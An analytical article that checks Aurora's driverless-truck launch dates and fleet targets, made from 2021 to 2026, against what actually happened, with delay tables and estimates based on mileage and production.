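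### The 2021 dates for trucks and ride-hailing

When Aurora announced in July 2021 that it would list on the stock market, it told investors to expect driverless trucks in late 2023 and driverless ride-hailing in late 2024, but it missed both dates.

By November 2022, Aurora had delayed the planned launch of Aurora Horizon, its trucking service, from 2023 to the end of 2024. The company's announcement quoted Urmson as saying that it remained "squarely focused on executing our plan" to launch by then, and did not mention the earlier date (Aurora, 2022).

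Aurora has not launched the ride-hailing service and no longer lists it as a product. In November 2022, its standard company description named two products, Horizon for trucking and Connect for ride-hailing. In July 2026, Aurora (2026) described its system as designed to drive ride-hailing cars as well as trucks, but named only a trucking product. Putting trucks first may have been a sensible use of limited money, but Aurora has missed its ride-hailing target by almost two years so far.

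### From "Feature Complete" to the October 2024 delay

In April 2023 Aurora announced that its self-driving system was "Feature Complete", meaning that the software had every capability it needed for the first route, between Dallas and Houston. Aurora still had to make each capability reliable and then prove it for the safety case. That took another two years, slightly longer than the 21 months between the listing announcement and Feature Complete.

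On 30 October 2024, two months before the deadline, Aurora postponed the launch to April 2025. The safety case was 97 percent complete, but Aurora still had to validate the trucks' driving on surface streets and through some kinds of freeway construction. Finishing the safety case took almost six months.

Surface streets matter even to a freeway service, because the trucks have to get from the freeway to a terminal. In Houston that means seven miles of ordinary roads, according to Aurora's *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026). Construction is hard because lanes move and signs contradict the map. In the same letter, in May 2026, Aurora was still promising a software release that would cover "the full spectrum of complex construction scenarios" on its highway routes, as well as heavier rain. So Aurora met its April 2025 date partly by launching before its trucks could handle all of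 these conditions.

Aurora defended the delay by saying that safety came before the date. This is consistent with Urmson's 2022 pledge not to launch until the safety case was complete. It is a good reason for not launching in December 2024, but it doesn't explain why the company had chosen a date it could not meet. Investors were disappointed, and the share price fell.

### Was the delay within the "margin of error"?

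Urmson said the new date was within the margin of error that Aurora had already conveyed. That is a fair description of how uncertain the work was. Aurora set its end-of-2024 target at least 26 months ahead, and a four-month delay on a plan of that length is small for a technology that nobody had launched before.

It is much less convincing as a description of what Aurora had told people. In November 2022 Urmson said "by the end of 2024", and a date given with "by" normally already includes any margin. A year later Aurora (2023) quoted him as saying its teams were preparing for an "on schedule commercial launch". Neither phrase suggests that the launch might come in the spring of 2025.

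The best evidence in Urmson's favor is the safety pledge, which made every date conditional. Aurora's filings also carry the usual legal warning that its plans may not work out. But a warning that applies equally to a delay of four months and a delay of four years doesn't indicate how large the error is likely to be. Urmson may have spoken more cautiously on other occasions, but based on these two statements, investors had reason to expect a launch in 2024.

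### The launch in spring 2025 and the return of the observer

Aurora announced on 1 May 2025 that it had begun regular driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston. Its truck had made its first driverless trips in the last days of April, with Urmson riding in the back on the first one. This is probably why reports disagree about the month. Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026) dates the launch to May, while Briefly's *Aurora will have 'hundreds' of driverless trucks on the road* gives April. Judged by when the deliveries began, Aurora met its target with a few days to spare.

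In mid-May PACCAR, which made the trucks, asked Aurora to put a person in the driver's seat because of prototype parts in the truck. Aurora said it did not think the person was needed for safety, but it agreed. Observers had already ridden in the back on some trips, and one would now sit in the front.

Briefly calls these people safety drivers, which would mean that Aurora had stopped running driverless trucks. Aurora calls them observers and says that its system remains responsible for the whole trip, including pulling over if something fails. If that is right, the trucks were still driverless in the sense that matters for Urmson's forecasts. But a person in the driver's seat can see the road and reach the brake, and outsiders can't easily check that the person would never use it. Paying someone to sit in the cab also removes much of the commercial benefit.

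There are therefore two delays to measure, one to the first driverless deliveries and one to the launch of trucks that could run without an observer. Lockridge (2026) reported the second launch on 22 July 2026 in *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight*. The figures below are rounded to the nearest month.

| Launch target for trucks | When Aurora gave it | Delay to first driverless deliveries (late April 2025) | Delay to second launch, without an observer (22 July 2026) |
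|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | July 2021 | 16 months | 31 months |
| End of 2024 | By November 2022 | 4 months | 19 months |
| April 2025 | 30 October 2024 | None | 15 months |

The second measure is closer to what Aurora was selling. A haulier that buys a driverless service expects not to need a person in the cab, and for 14 months Aurora could not offer that. The measure is still harsh on the company, because its trucks did run with nobody in the driver's seat for about two weeks in spring 2025.

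Aurora's launch forecasts became more accurate as the launch approached. In July 2021 it expected to need about 29 months and took 45. In November 2022 it expected to need 26 months and took 30. One would hope to see this improvement from a company learning how long its own work takes. The observer interrupted it because a supplier objected, a reason outside Aurora's safety case.

### Fleet targets for 2025

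Aurora's fleet targets have the same problem as its launch dates, in that later ones replaced earlier ones before they fell due.

| Fleet target | When Aurora gave it | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to ten driverless trucks at launch, starting with one | October 2024 | April 2025 | Started with one |
| "Tens" of driverless trucks | By spring 2025 | End of 2025 | Cut to ten before it fell due |
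| Ten driverless trucks | October 2025 | End of 2025 | Unclear; the mileage could have come from fewer |
| Trucks that need no observer | October 2025 | End of June 2026 | Launched 22 July 2026 |
| "Hundreds" of driverless trucks, later 200 | October 2025 | End of 2026 | 25 trucks operating on 29 July 2026; not yet due |

Aurora's original target was "tens" of trucks, which has to mean at least twenty. *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3* (Transport Topics, 2025) reports that Urmson told analysts he expected "10 trucks operating driverlessly at the end of this year", with the number rising during the last quarter. That was half the target at best, and no more than Aurora had once thought it might have at launch. Urmson later described the year differently, and is quoted in Briefly as saying that 2025 was about "how do we build it to the point where it's scalable".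 That was not the target Aurora had set, though it may well have been the better use of the time.

Aurora's driverless mileage gives a rough check on how many trucks were at work. The total passed 100,000 miles in early October 2025, according to Aurora's *Third Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025), and 250,000 in January 2026, according to its *Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026), an increase of about 45,000 miles a month. In spring 2026, the driverless trucks working for one customer, Werner, averaged more than 4,000 miles a week each. At that rate, three trucks could have driven the whole distance. Ten trucks would have averaged only about 1,000 miles a week each, so the mileage is consistent with ten trucks only if they were lightly used.

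Aurora's driverless mileage did not grow faster in the first half of 2026 either. The total reached 370,000 in April, and *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) puts it at 440,000 as of June. That is about 40,000 miles a month from January to April and 35,000 from April to June. The sources don't always give the day of each total, so the small decline may not be real, but there is no sign that the pace increased. Aurora said in its May letter that it was running a "leaner active fleet" and using it harder. Supervised trucks still drove most of the miles. By the end of April, Aurora had driven more than 5.3 million commercial miles, only about 7 percent of them driverless.

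Aurora reported no collisions caused by its system in those driverless miles. An observer sat in the driver's seat for nearly all of them, except during the first few weeks.

### The second-generation trucks

Aurora got around PACCAR's objection by buying ordinary International LT tractors instead and hiring Roush Industries, an engineering company, to fit them with Aurora's second-generation hardware. Aurora expects this hardware to cost half as much as the first version and last a million miles. FreightWaves' *Aurora expands driverless routes to El Paso* reported in autumn 2025 that these trucks would run without an observer from the second quarter of 2026.

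On 6 May 2026 Aurora still described the launch as imminent and planned for that quarter. It announced the launch on 22 July, three weeks after the quarter ended, which was a small delay by Aurora's standards. The new International trucks ran with nobody behind the wheel, as the company had promised, but there were few of them. A week later Urmson told analysts that Aurora had 25 trucks operating, of which "a handful" were Internationals. He did not say that all the others were driverless.

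### Will there be 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026?

Aurora's target for the end of 2026 has become slightly smaller over time. In autumn 2025 the company spoke of "hundreds" of driverless trucks. In May 2026 it said "more than 200", and in July it said 200, although Urmson still said "hundreds" in the same announcement. On the July call he said "a couple of hundred trucks operating", without the word "driverless".

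Aurora seems to have enough demand, since it said in July that it had already allocated all 200 trucks to customers. Building them fast enough is harder. Urmson expected 20 to 25 International trucks by the end of September, which left about 175 to add in the last three months of the year.

Whether that was possible depends on how quickly Roush could increase production. Aurora said Roush would reach a rate of 1,000 trucks a year in October. FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026) gave the deadline for the same rate as the end of the year, and Paxton expected it in 2027. The difference matters a great deal:

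- At the full rate from 1 October, Roush would build about 83 trucks a month, or 250 by the end of December. Aurora would pass its target easily.
- If production rose steadily from almost nothing in October to the full rate at the end of December, Roush would build about 125. With the September trucks, Aurora would have about 150 Internationals, and it would still fall short if it also counted the 20 or so older trucks.

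Aurora's revenue forecast suggests that it expected most of the trucks to arrive late in 2026. It said 200 trucks would earn about $80 million a year, or $20 million a quarter, but it forecast only $8 million for the last quarter of 2026, which is what about 80 trucks would earn if they worked the whole quarter. On that schedule, a production delay of a few weeks would push many of the trucks into January.

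There are signs of such a delay. On 17 November 2026, PR Newswire carried *AUR Loss Alert* (2026), a notice to Aurora's investors about a 13 percent fall in the share price and possible misrepresentations about "production delays". Law firms often publish notices like this after a sharp fall to find clients, so it is not evidence of fraud. But if production was behind schedule in November, Aurora will probably miss the target. Whether it meets the 31 December 2026 deadline depends on how many trucks are running without an observer by then, since Aurora's May letter tied the target to the new trucks.

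### Plans for 2027 and 2028

The largest planned order is for 500 trucks, from Hirschbach Motor Lines, one of Aurora's first customers. 中财网's *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026) reports that Hirschbach plans to add them to its fleet in 2027 and 2028. By May 2026 the two companies had signed only a memorandum of understanding, with a final agreement due later in the year. Hirschbach would own the trucks and pay Aurora for the driving, at a target price of more than $0.85 a mile. Aurora currently runs the service itself and aims to charge more than $2 a mile, so it will need many more trucks to earn the same revenue under the new arrangement.

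Several other dates depend on Aurora's partners. Volvo plans to start driverless operations with Aurora's system in the first quarter of 2027 and to build hundreds of the trucks that year. Aumovio, a car-parts maker, is due to start producing Aurora's third-generation hardware in the second half of 2027, in a factory meant to supply tens of thousands of trucks. In October 2026, FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026) reported that Aurora expected its 2027 revenue to be 150 percent above its late-2026 level.

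PACCAR and Aurora are working on trucks that would leave PACCAR's factories with the third-generation hardware installed. But PACCAR's chief executive, Preston Feight, said in July 2026 that the company did not yet plan to remove drivers from its autonomous trucks.
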